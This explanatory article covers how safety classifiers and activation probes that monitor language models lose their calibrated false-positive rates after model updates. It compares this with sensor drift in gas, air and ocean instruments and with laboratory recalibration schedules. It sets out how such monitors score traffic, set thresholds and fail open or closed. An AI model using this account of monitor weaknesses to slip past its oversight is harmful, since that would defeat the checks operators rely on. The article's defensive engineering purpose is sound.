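# Recalibrating AI safety classifiers after model updates: what sensor calibration teaches, and how often to check

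## What is a safety classifier's calibration, and how can a model update disturb it?

A safety classifier is an automated detector that scores a prompt, an output or a language model's internal state for harm, and flags anything that scores at or above a threshold. Companies run these classifiers beside their public models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop all of them. A flag can block a reply, trigger human review or send the conversation to a slower, more thorough classifier. The underlying model is the language model whose inputs, outputs or internal state the classifier reads. Providers often update this model by releasing new weights, fine-tuning old ones, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantisation), or editing the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

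Suppose an operator wants the classifier to flag 1% of benign prompts. The operator runs several thousand harmless prompts through the system and sets the threshold at the score that one in a hundred reaches. Some months later, the provider replaces the underlying model but leaves the classifier and threshold unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, start from this situation and point out that the operator still believes the control flags 1%. The actual rate may no longer be 1%, because that figure depended on the classifier, the threshold and the old model together.

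### Scores, thresholds and counts

A classifier gives more suspicious items higher scores and flags those that pass a threshold. With 1,000 benign prompts and a target flag rate of 1%, Shire and Kim's rule puts the threshold near the tenth-highest benign score. The threshold therefore depends on a few harmless prompts that happen to look suspicious, and a modest change in their scores can change the flag rate a great deal.

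A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags. These two rates at the threshold in use are its operating point. The invented counts below show one classifier at one operating point, first on a balanced test set and then on live traffic in which 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
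|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, harmful | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Test set, benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Live traffic, harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Live traffic, benign | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The false-positive rate is 1% and the true-positive rate 70% on both the test set and live traffic. On the test set, 700 of 710 flags are correct, or nearly 99%. In live traffic, only 70 of 1,069 are, or 6.5%. The classifier has not changed, but harmless prompts in live traffic outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the 1% of them that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the true detections. If a fraction π of traffic is harmful, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). Most real use of language models is benign, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) notes, so π is small for a deployed classifier, which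 lowers the share of its flags that are correct.

In the same example, if an update doubles the false-positive rate to 2% and the true-positive rate stays the same, reviewers face 1,998 false alarms for the same 70 real cases, and 3.4% of flags are correct. Shire and Kim say that a classifier fails closed when its false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubles, and fails open when that rate falls to half or less. Reviewers see fewer false alarms when a classifier fails open, but whatever lowered the scores of benign prompts may have lowered the scores of harmful ones too. The operator can re-measure the false-positive rate with only a stored set of benign prompts (a reference set), but measuring the true-positive rate requires labeled harmful prompts, which are harder to collect and keep secret.

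The false-alarm rate also depends on what the operator counts. Gao (2026) observes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that false alarms burden people per task, while evaluations usually count them per row of a dataset. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, may give the classifier a chance to raise a false alarm at each step. If each step has probability p of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a harmless task of n steps draws at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 10, that is 9.6%. A new model that takes twenty steps to do the same work raises the figure to 18%, even if the classifier scores each step as it did before.

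Most papers on these detectors report none of the above. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Suppose four benign prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three harmful ones score 4, 6 and 7. The harmful prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the detector flags scores of 6 or higher, it catches two of the harmful prompts and flags no benign ones. If an update then adds 3 to every score, the AUROC stays the same because the order hasn't changed, but the same threshold now flags two of the four benign prompts. AUROC measures ranking without using a threshold, so it can't detect this kind of failure. In Gao's account, an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, rather than an AUROC.

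### Three meanings of "calibration"

Writers use "calibration" to mean three things across the engineering and machine-learning literature.

Instrument calibration is the oldest kind. The JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step relates known values from measurement standards, with their uncertainties, to the instrument's indications. The second uses that relation to convert later indications into measurement results. For example, a technician puts a thermometer in a bath known from a reference to be at 50.0 °C, records that the thermometer reads 50.3, repeats this at other temperatures and issues a table of corrections. This doesn't change the thermometer, and altering it to read 50.0 is a separate step called adjustment.

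Probability calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the prompts to which it gives an 80% chance of harm are harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to classifiers built from language models and treat an error above 10% as poor.

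The last meaning is setting a threshold so that it delivers a target rate, such as flagging 1% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim say this is what they mean by a calibrated guardrail, and it could be called "operating-point calibration". Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, rescales a detector's scores so that one benign item in 1,000 always scores 0.5 or higher. On a probability-calibrated scale, 0.5 would mean an even chance of harm. Berlin prefers false-positive rates because they depend only on benign scores, whereas probabilities also depend on how common harmful items are. For example, if a classifier has perfect probability calibration on a balanced test set, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a prompt is harmful. In traffic with 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, the odds become 4 to 999, so the same score means a 0.4%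 chance of harm, even though the classifier's false-positive rate is unchanged.

Correcting a classifier's confidence can also leave its error rates unchanged. Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence, divides the classifier's raw log-odds by a constant. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, points out that this changes the stated confidence but not the predicted labels or the ordering of items. Both error rates therefore stay the same if the threshold is 0.5. If an operator flags only items scoring above 0.9, the rescaling can move some of them below the threshold by pulling scores towards 0.5, so the threshold needs rescaling too.

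Instrument calibration concerns how sensors drift and when they should go back to a laboratory. Operating-point calibration is the main concern when a model update affects a classifier: what the update does, which checks reveal the damage, how to repair it and how often to check. Probability calibration matters where somebody uses the score as a probability, for example to decide which uncertain items go to a human, and it comes up mostly with text classifiers. The analogy between classifiers and sensors is only approximate, because it compares operating-point calibration with instrument calibration. Recalibrating a classifier means re-measuring its operating point and then correcting the threshold, the mapping of scores or the weights. A metrologist would call the measurement "calibration" and most of the correction "adjustment".

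### What the classifier reads

How much a model update can disturb a classifier depends on the classifier's input. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. In the simplest design described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe averages one layer's activations over the whole prompt into a vector x and computes w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks.

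A text classifier takes only the text of prompts or outputs as input. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers, for example, are language models fine-tuned for this task. OpenAI's free moderation service, described in its guide *Moderation*, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, and customers can build their own rules on those scores. According to Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, text classifiers are easier to reuse across models but have no access to the model's internal state before it writes. Activation probes use that state, but each depends on the internal geometry of one particular set of weights. Leaving a probe frozen while the weights change relies on what Duan calls an "implicit contract" that the geometry will remain stable.

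A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. The operator gives it a fixed instruction and the text to be judged, then extracts the verdict from its reply. This judge has no threshold to go wrong, although an operator who wants one can read the probability that the judge assigns to the "flag" answer, as Hu does. Judges are expensive, so Kramár and colleagues also study a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes anything the probe scores at or below the lower threshold, flags anything at or above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the judge. An update that moves the probe's scores therefore also changes how much traffic goes to the judge and how much the operator pays.

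### How an update reaches the classifier

There are five routes, and a major release can open several of them on the same day.

The most direct way an update can disturb a probe's calibration is by changing the model's activations. The new weights turn the same prompt into different numbers, which the probe still multiplies by the vector w it learned from the old activations. If the activations for benign prompts have shifted even slightly along w, their scores shift together and some cross the threshold. An update can also change more than the weights. Shire and Kim count the released configuration as part of an update, and in part of their study they also count the prompt format, because some releases change the text the model reads around the user's words. For example, the chat versions of Llama 3.1 add a default block of system text that the Llama 3 versions did not have. None of these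 changes affect a text classifier that sees only the user's prompt.

A model update can disturb the calibration of a classifier that reads outputs, because the new model writes differently. OpenAI warns in its guide that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. A model that explains its refusals at length could therefore raise the flag rate while behaving more safely than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues scored the outputs of ten models to see how much a text classifier depends on which model wrote the text.

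Users also change their behavior after an update. If the new model accepts longer documents, users will send them, and attackers will replace tricks that no longer work with others. Kramár and colleagues treat the move from short prompts to long ones as one of the shifts under which a production probe has to keep working. These changes come more slowly than the other effects of an update, because people take time to learn what a new model can do, so a check on release day would miss most of them.

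The model inside the classifier can also change. OpenAI says that it will keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that customers' rules based on category scores "may need recalibration over time". This is an update to the detector, not to the underlying model, but the operator has the same problem of applying an old threshold to new scores. Berlin describes this problem as routine in security work, where teams constantly retrain detectors and the raw scores tend to change each time.

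Finally, someone may rewrite the policy that defines harm. The correct answer can then change even though the prompt, the activations and the score stay the same. Successive releases of Llama Guard changed the list of hazards, so Shire and Kim left them out of their main comparisons. A difference between two such releases would combine the effects of a change in the model and a change in the policy.

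### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

In both sensors and classifiers, drift is a change over time in the relation between a reading or score and what it is meant to indicate. Statisticians sort its causes by which part of the data has changed. If x is the classifier's input and y is the true label, harmful or benign, then covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the chance of harm given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x) itself, so that the same input deserves a different label. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, while *Drift Happens* (2026) uses the narrower definition and adds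 that the forms rarely occur alone.

A rewritten policy is the clearest case of concept drift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) traces to a change in the definition of a label. Longer prompts and a new writing style are mostly covariate shift, and more attackers sending the same kinds of attack is label shift. A new model inside the classifier fits none of the three, since the data have not changed. Changed activations are harder to categorize because the answer depends on what the classifier takes as input. A text classifier sees no shift, since the text and its label are the same. A probe's input x is the activation vector, and a vector that used to come from harmful prompts may now come from harmless ones. For the probe, this is both covariate shift and concept drift, even though the definition of harm has not changed.

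Under label shift, only the mix of classes changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that a fixed classifier then keeps the same true-positive and false-positive rates, although the share of its flags that are correct changes. Their example is a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of patients in summer and 5% in January. If the disease still looks the same on an X-ray, the detector's known error rates are enough to work out how common pneumonia has become. An operator who sees the flag rate jump after a model update cannot reason this way, because the cause could be either more attackers or higher scores on benign traffic. Live traffic alone cannot separate the two, but running the same stored prompts through the old and new models can.

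## How and why do physical sensors drift?

When a reading changes, either the quantity has changed or the instrument has. Repeating a calibration against the same known value shows which. In *Argo salinity*, Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023) describe drift as a change in the instrument's bias, the systematic part of its error. Once someone has measured the bias, they can correct for it. The random part, or noise, varies between readings, and only averaging reduces it.

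### What changes inside a sensor

Metal-oxide gas sensors drift badly, so engineers have studied them closely. Each sensor has a thin layer of metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes when gas molecules bind to its surface. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) traces most of the drift to aging and poisoning. Aging is a slow reorganization of the surface. Poisoning happens when gases from earlier measurements or other contaminants bind to the surface and come off slowly or never.

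Other sensors have other parts that deteriorate. Many cheap air-quality monitors use electrochemical cells, which run out of electrolyte after about two years. One such cell responds to both ozone and nitrogen dioxide, so its maker adds a filter that removes the ozone. As the filter wears out, the sensor increasingly counts ozone as nitrogen dioxide. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* (Hojeily, Covert and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in New York City.

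Drift depends on use as well as age. The ozone filter can absorb only a limited total dose, which it reaches in about 400 days at the average ozone level in Queens and sooner in more polluted air. Dennler and colleagues examined data from 72 gas sensors in a wind tunnel and found the strongest drift near the center line, where gas concentrations should have been highest. This suggests that exposure to the gas caused some of the drift. If so, two identical sensors of the same age can drift by different amounts.

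Temperature and humidity also change a sensor's readings, but the effect usually disappears when the earlier conditions return. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, call aging and poisoning first-order drift, and the effects of uncontrolled conditions second-order drift. Dennler and colleagues define drift more strictly, as a change in response to the same gas under the same conditions. Outdoors, the effects of aging and weather are hard to separate because the sensor ages while the seasons change.

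Mechanical damage is more abrupt. Dropping a pressure gauge or loading a scale far beyond its limit can permanently bend a part. The reading then changes at once and stays changed.

### Offset and gain

The simplest model of a drifting sensor is a straight line whose two parameters change over time:

y = a(t) + b(t)x + noise

Here x is the true value and y is the reading. The offset a(t) is the average reading when the true value is zero. The gain b(t), also called sensitivity, is how much the reading rises when the true value rises by one unit. Suppose a sensor leaves the laboratory with an offset of 0 and a gain of 1, and a year later has an offset of 6 and a gain of 0.9. Ignoring noise, its readings are:

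| True value | Reading when new | Reading after a year | After subtracting the offset only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 96 | 90 |

At a true value of 60 the two errors cancel, so a technician who checked the sensor only at that point would find nothing wrong. Checking it at 0 and 100 gives readings of 6 and 96, so the offset is 6 and the gain is (96 − 6)/100 = 0.9. The right correction is therefore (y − 6)/0.9. Re-zeroing the sensor without correcting its gain leaves every reading 10% too low, including the one at 60 that was right before. If the sensor triggers an alarm, drift can make the alarm go off too early or too late, depending on its threshold. Without any correction, an alarm set at 20 goes off at a true value of 15.6, while one set at 90 does not go off until 93.3.

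The offset and gain can change over time in several ways. A steady trend is the easiest to correct. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost CO2 Sensors Using Reference Instruments and Standard Gases*, indoor carbon dioxide sensors drifted by −0.09 ± 0.03 parts per million (ppm) a day, or about −33 ppm a year. With this trend corrected, the overall error was below 1% of the ambient concentration after more than a year of use.

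A random walk is harder to correct. The offset moves by a small random amount each day, and the movements add up. If the daily movements are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, the standard deviation of the total is 0.2 × √100 = 2 units after 100 days and 4 units after 400. The expected change is zero, so the operator has no trend to subtract and can only measure the offset again.

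A sudden step, such as one caused by dropping a gauge, happens without warning. A later check can reveal the step, but not which readings since the previous check were wrong. Real sensors often combine these forms of drift. In the wind-tunnel data, Dennler and colleagues found jumps in the baseline between recording sessions and substantial drift within some sessions.

### Gas sensors over three years

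The best-known record of sensor drift comes from the University of California, San Diego, where Vergara and colleagues exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases over three years (*Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, 2012). *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how a computer injected the gases in random order into a small sealed chamber, with clean air before and after each one. The team divided the 13,910 measurements into ten batches by date.

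The task is to identify the gas from the sensors' responses. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) gives the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on either the first batch or the batch just before the one being tested.

| Batch under test | Months | Trained on batch 1 | Trained on the previous batch |
|---|---|---|---|
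| 2 | 3–10 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61% | 88% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 16 | 18% | 56% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28% | 43% |
| 7 | 21 | 29% | 84% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20% | 92% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 36 | 34% | 23% |

Random guessing among six gases would be right about 17% of the time, so by month 16 the classifier trained on the first batch was barely better than chance. Drift is probably not the only reason, because the first batch has only 445 measurements and the mix of gases varies a lot between batches, with no toluene in batches 3 to 5. But accuracy was still only 34% on batch 10, which has 600 measurements of each gas.

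Training on the previous batch raised average accuracy from 39% to 68%, but on batch 10 the newer classifier did worse than the one trained three years earlier. Vergara and colleagues' ensemble of classifiers trained at different times averaged 80%. A method that also used 50 labeled measurements from each new batch reached 92%.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, ran a similar test with a small neural network. Its accuracy was 93% on held-out measurements from the first batch and averaged 39% on later ones. They had subtracted each sensor's median within each batch, which should remove a simple change of offset. The errors therefore suggest that the drift was more complicated. Average accuracy was 89% when they trained the network on all earlier batches instead of only the first.

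Wörner and colleagues recorded 62 newer metal-oxide sensors for a year under controlled conditions. They measured each sensor's resistance in clean air and divided the standard deviation of these baselines by their mean. Depending on the sensor, this ratio was 0.4% to 1.2% within a day and 26% to 41% over the year. The two figures were almost uncorrelated across sensors (r = −0.08), so a sensor's stability within a day did not predict how much it drifted over the year.

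Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. The wind-tunnel experiment tested ten gases over 16 months, but the experimenters recorded each gas in a separate period, often weeks apart. Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, and it still named the gas correctly 94% of the time. It had learned what the sensors' baseline was during the period when each gas was recorded. At least 17 publications had used the data to test gas classifiers, and Dennler and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figures in those publications are very likely too high.

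### Air monitors and ocean floats

Hojeily and colleagues built 60 packages of low-cost air sensors and used them at 38 sites in the New York City area. They later returned 25 packages, then 98 to 424 days old, to a site with reference instruments. Packages less than 300 days old had almost no average bias for nitrogen dioxide. Most older ones read too high, some by about 50%, as expected from the worn ozone filters. For carbon monoxide, packages under 250 days old read about 10% low and those over 300 days old read about 10% high. The bias for fine particles did not depend strongly on age. All these errors remained after a correction meant to allow for aging. Some sensors hold up better. *Feasibility of low-cost particle sensor types* found only modest changes in the calibration of two models of particle sensor over two years.

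The Argo program measures the ocean with robotic floats, which have collected more than two million profiles of temperature and salinity at different depths. The floats calculate salinity from the water's electrical conductivity. Wong and colleagues examined the profiles from 2000 to 2021 and found that about 10% had a correctable bias towards high salinity and 4% towards low salinity. Another 12% could not be corrected because of severe drift or other faults, 54% had no identifiable bias, and the rest had not yet been evaluated. About 90% of the correctable errors were smaller than 0.03, on a scale where typical seawater is about 35. An error of 0.03 is less than 0.1% of that value, but the program aims for an accuracy of 0.01.

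The direction of Argo's drift changed with the hardware. Low readings were most common in 2001 and 2002, at about 28% of profiles. Early floats spent 6 to 18 hours at the surface sending their data by satellite, and contaminants collected on the sensors. A faster satellite link cut this to about half an hour, and the problem declined. High readings peaked at about 17% of profiles in 2017 and 2018, after a protective material in one manufacturer's sensors began to deteriorate early. Because the high readings all erred in the same direction, averaging over many floats did not cancel the errors. Several salinity datasets that included uncorrected readings showed a false rise in global ocean salinity. According to *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products* in Eos, the rise was large enough to imply that sea level was falling by about 1 mm a year.

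### Correction without a laboratory visit

Argo's operators seldom recover a float, and bringing in hundreds of air sensors for recalibration would cancel much of the saving from buying cheap ones. Diez, Lacy and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Long-term evaluation of commercial air quality sensors*, a three-year study of 43 devices in British cities, that a laboratory calibration may not hold outdoors, because other gases and the weather affect the readings. Operators therefore look for something in the field whose value they know well enough to use as a reference.

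The most direct method is co-location. The operator places the sensor beside a reference instrument, usually for at least a month, and fits a formula that converts the sensor's readings into the reference values. This assumes that both instruments sample the same air and that later conditions will resemble those during the comparison. A month covers only one season. When Hojeily and colleagues varied the length of the comparison, average errors approached their minimum only after 40 to 70 weeks, depending on the pollutant. Unusual events can also make later conditions differ from those during the comparison. When smoke from Canadian wildfires reached New York in June 2023, the typical error for fine particles rose from 14% to 24% of the average concentration, probably because smoke particles differ from the city's usual ones.

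To avoid repeated visits, Hojeily and colleagues kept one package beside the reference instruments for 16 months and used it to derive the formula for all the others. Each of the other packages first spent about a month next to it, so the team could convert its raw signals to the same scale. The method assumes that the packages in the field age the same way as the one that stayed.

Operators can also correct a sensor in place by comparing it with nearby stations. *Establishing A Sustainable Low-Cost Air Quality Monitoring Setup*, a survey of such methods, describes several networks that compared sensors with reference stations between 1 and 4 a.m., when they assumed pollution was nearly the same across the area. If it isn't, the correction removes a real local difference. According to the survey, this method can correct only offset and gain. *Data-Driven Machine Learning Calibration Propagation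 in A Hybrid Sensor Network* describes networks in which a calibrated mobile sensor serves as the reference for fixed sensors as it passes them. An error in the mobile sensor would then spread to every sensor it corrects. Comparing sensors only with one another can miss a shared manufacturing fault like Argo's, which can make them all drift in the same direction.

The remaining option is a natural baseline, a place or time where the quantity is known to stay nearly constant. For example, carbon dioxide in an office that is empty and well ventilated overnight falls close to the outdoor level, so the lowest nightly reading can be used to correct the offset. The correction fails if people work there all night. One value is also not enough to separate offset from gain, as the reading at 60 in the earlier example shows.

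Argo analysts compare each float's deep readings with measurements from nearby ships, because salinity changes very slowly in deep water. They then fit a factor that multiplies the float's conductivity, which corrects its gain. Judging whether a slow change comes from the sensor or the ocean takes a long series of readings, so corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement. Wong and colleagues compared corrected profiles with ship data and found an average difference close to zero, with 64% of profiles within 0.01. Only about a fifth of the profiles had a ship measurement close enough for the comparison, and the comparison was not fully independent because analysts had used the same ship database to make the corrections.

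## How do laboratories decide when an instrument is due for recalibration?

A laboratory can send an instrument for calibration whenever it likes, unlike Argo's analysts, who depend on ships that happen to measure the water near a float. The laboratory therefore has to choose a recalibration interval, the longest time or amount of use it will allow between calibrations. Each calibration costs money and takes the instrument out of service. A longer interval means fewer calibrations, but the laboratory may have to withdraw or repeat more work if the instrument turns out to be wrong.

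The international guideline on when to recalibrate instruments comes from ILAC, an association of the bodies that accredit laboratories, and OIML, an intergovernmental organization for legal metrology. The 2022 edition, *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (ILAC-G24 / OIML D 10), replaced the 2007 edition, *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*. Both editions describe five ways to revise the interval between calibrations, and neither identifies one as the best.

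### What a calibration records

A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. NASA's *Metrology and Calibration* (2024) adds that each calibration in the chain contributes to the measurement uncertainty, which is the range around the reported value where the true value could plausibly lie. For example, a workshop may check its thermometer against one at an accredited laboratory, which was itself checked against a national standard. If the workshop, laboratory and national standard contribute independent uncertainties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 °C, the total is √(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.06 °C.

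The tolerance is the largest error the user can accept. (The preferred term in the international vocabulary is "maximum permissible error", but much of the calibration literature uses "tolerance".) Uncertainty matters most when the measured error is close to the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.5 units and the technician finds an error of 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.1, the instrument may already be out of tolerance.

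When an instrument arrives, the technician first measures it before adjusting anything, which gives the "as-found" value. If the error is too large, the technician adjusts the instrument and calibrates it again, because the first calibration no longer applies. The second result is the "as-left" value. Castrup (2005), in *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, defines drift as the as-found value minus the as-left value from the previous visit. The first three columns below come from Castrup's sample records.

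| Date | As found | As left | Drift since last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2003 | 5.173 | 5.073 | |
| 11 July 2003 | 5.123 | 5.048 | +0.050 |
| 31 December 2003 | 4.633 | 4.993 | −0.415 |
| 15 May 2004 | 4.915 | 5.126 | −0.078 |

Between July and December the reading fell by 0.415. A technician who adjusted the instrument before measuring it would have recorded only the as-left values, 5.048 and 4.993, which differ by just 0.055. Unless someone checked the instrument between visits, the as-found value, measured before any adjustment, is the only evidence of how far it drifted. It also shows whether the results since July are in doubt. *Recommended Calibration Interval* (2010), from NIST, the US national measurement institute, therefore advises that calibration reports give both as-found and as-left data.

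Many laboratories used to record only whether an instrument passed. Castrup argues for keeping the measured values, because they show the direction and speed of drift and because an analyst needs fewer of them than pass/fail results to calculate a recalibration interval. Two instruments with errors of 0.05 and 0.49 both pass a tolerance of 0.5, but the second probably needs attention much sooner.

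### The first interval

A new instrument has no calibration record, so someone with the right technical knowledge has to estimate how long it will stay within tolerance. ILAC and OIML list factors to consider, including the required measurement uncertainty, the manufacturer's advice, expected wear, the surroundings and published data on similar devices.

NIST recommends no set recalibration interval for instruments in general, but it publishes initial intervals for weights-and-measures laboratories. *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (GMP 11, 2019) sets them at 12 months for a balance, 36 months for a high-grade platinum resistance thermometer and 120 months for an 18-inch steel rule. Cast-iron weights start at 6 months, until the laboratory has enough data to show that they are stable. No interval in these laboratories may exceed ten years without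 an exceptional analysis of the data. GMP 11 does not accept "as needed" as a complete policy, or a shortage of money or staff as a reason to extend an interval.

The first calibration interval is a guess, so the laboratory has to revise it. In their 2007 guidance, ILAC and OIML advised against keeping any interval fixed without review. The 2022 edition makes an exception where a standard or prescribed method sets the interval. It also recommends calibrating new equipment more often at first so that any trend shows up early.

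### Staircase adjustment

The simplest method changes the interval after every routine calibration. Under the 2007 rule, the laboratory extends the interval if the as-found error is within, for example, 80% of the tolerance, and shortens it if the error is outside the tolerance. Under the 2022 rule, the laboratory shortens it as soon as the error exceeds that percentage. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a limit of 80% (0.4), both rules allow a longer interval after an error of 0.3 and require a shorter one after an error of 0.6. After an error of 0.45, only the 2022 rule requires a shorter interval.

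The method takes little effort because the laboratory needs only the latest as-found value. But AASHTO re:source, a US program that assesses construction-materials laboratories, points out that each change to the interval is based on a single calibration. One lucky result can lengthen the interval of a poor instrument. Treating every instrument separately also makes the calibration workload uneven. ILAC and OIML warn against letting the method produce extremely long intervals, because one failure could then cast doubt on a very large number of results.

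A less obvious weakness is that the step sizes determine how often instruments fail. Suppose a laboratory extends the interval by 10% after each pass and halves it after each failure. It takes about seven passes to undo one failure, so the interval settles around the length at which instruments pass 88% of calibrations. If the laboratory doubled the interval after each pass instead, the figure would be 50%. Neither rule includes a reliability target. According to Castrup, statisticians who examined such rules in the late 1960s and early 1970s concluded that the rules could not control the percentage of instruments in tolerance.

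### Control charts

A control chart plots repeated measurements of the same thing against time. From the chart, the laboratory calculates how much the instrument drifts and how widely its results scatter, and from these it can work out an interval. Suppose an instrument has a tolerance of 0.5 units, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a steady drift of 0.02 a month, and leaves the laboratory with no error. Reserving 0.1 of the tolerance for the uncertainty gives

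(0.5 − 0.1) / 0.02 = 20 months.

Without that reserve the answer would be 25 months, but by then the expected error would equal the tolerance, and the instrument would have about an even chance of being outside it. This is why Castrup advises against simply solving for the moment when the predicted drift reaches the limit. Castrup's alternative is to find the time T at which confidence that the instrument is still in tolerance falls to a chosen minimum. For an upper limit L, the equation is

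L = y₀ + d(T) + k√(u₀² + s(T)²)

where y₀ is the error the instrument left with, d(T) is the predicted drift, u₀ is the uncertainty of the calibration, s(T) is the uncertainty of the drift forecast and k depends on the confidence required.

In the example, if 0.1 is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the instrument has an 84% chance of being in tolerance at 20 months. Raising that chance to 95% requires a k of 1.645, which shortens the interval to 16.8 months. If the drift rate is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per month, the interval for 95% falls to 14.8 months. An instrument that left the laboratory reading 0.1 too high would reach the limit even sooner.

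The method needs a series of measurements and a good understanding of how the instrument varies. In return, the chart may reveal the cause of the drift or show that the manufacturer's specification is unrealistic. The calculation also works when calibration dates are irregular. ILAC and OIML recommend the method for objects with a single assigned value, such as a gauge block or a standard resistor, and say that it does not suit equipment without drift.

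Control charts are also useful between calibrations. The laboratory keeps a check standard, a stable item that it measures repeatedly to see whether the instrument's readings have changed. In the most precise weighings that NIST describes, every series includes a check standard. A t-test compares the check standard's measured value with its accepted value and can reveal a bias. An F-test compares the scatter of the weighings with the normal scatter for that process and can reveal a balance that has become noisier without becoming biased.

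Control charts usually have warning limits about two standard deviations from the mean. A stable process crosses them about once in twenty measurements by chance, so a crossing is a reason to investigate. Under GMP 11, a laboratory can set the initial calibration interval to the time before the first crossing for which it finds no correctable cause. When a balance's reading doesn't match its check weight, the weight may be at fault, because weights also wear and collect dirt.

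### Hours of use and in-service checks

Some instruments drift or wear depending on how they are used, so fixed calendar intervals suit them poorly. A standard lamp drifts according to how long it has burned, and a thermocouple wears out faster at extreme temperatures. The laboratory can fit a timer and recalibrate after a set number of operating hours, so that the cost of calibration rises and falls with use. The ozone filters in New York's air sensors are a similar case.

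Scheduling recalibration by running time fails if the instrument also drifts in storage, or if handling it or switching it on and off damages it. Many resistors and other passive devices have no running time to record. Timers add to the cost, and users can tamper with them. The calibration laboratory also can't predict when the next instrument will arrive.

With in-service checking, the user tests a few critical properties once a day or more often, using portable equipment or a purpose-built device that the guideline calls a "black box". If the instrument fails, it goes for a full calibration. This suits instruments that are far from a laboratory, because they travel only when they are known to need it. The *Kavlico Control of Inspection Manual*, from the sensor manufacturer Sensata, goes further by requiring no fixed calibration interval for equipment that staff regularly monitor with check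 standards under a documented process.

In-service checking is the only one of the five methods that ILAC and OIML rate as both highly reliable and low in effort. They qualify the reliability rating, however, because an instrument can fail in a property that the black box does not measure. In the earlier example of a sensor with an offset of 6 and a gain of 0.9, a daily check at a true value of 60 would pass every time, although the sensor misreads every other value. The black box can also drift, so it needs its own recalibration interval.

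### Statistical methods and reliability targets

A laboratory with many instruments of the same type can pool their calibration records. Each record gives the time since the previous calibration and whether the instrument was still in tolerance. An analyst fits a curve, R(t), for the share still in tolerance after time t, and sets the interval to the time at which the curve falls to a chosen level, the reliability target. *Establishment & Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2010), known as RP-1, is the standard handbook for designing such a system. It is published by NCSL International, which represents measurement laboratories.

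Suppose 90% of instruments are in tolerance after 12 months. If those still in tolerance fail at a constant rate λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt), and λ is −ln(0.90)/12, or 0.0088 a month. For a target of 95%, the interval is

−ln(0.95) / 0.0088 = 5.8 months.

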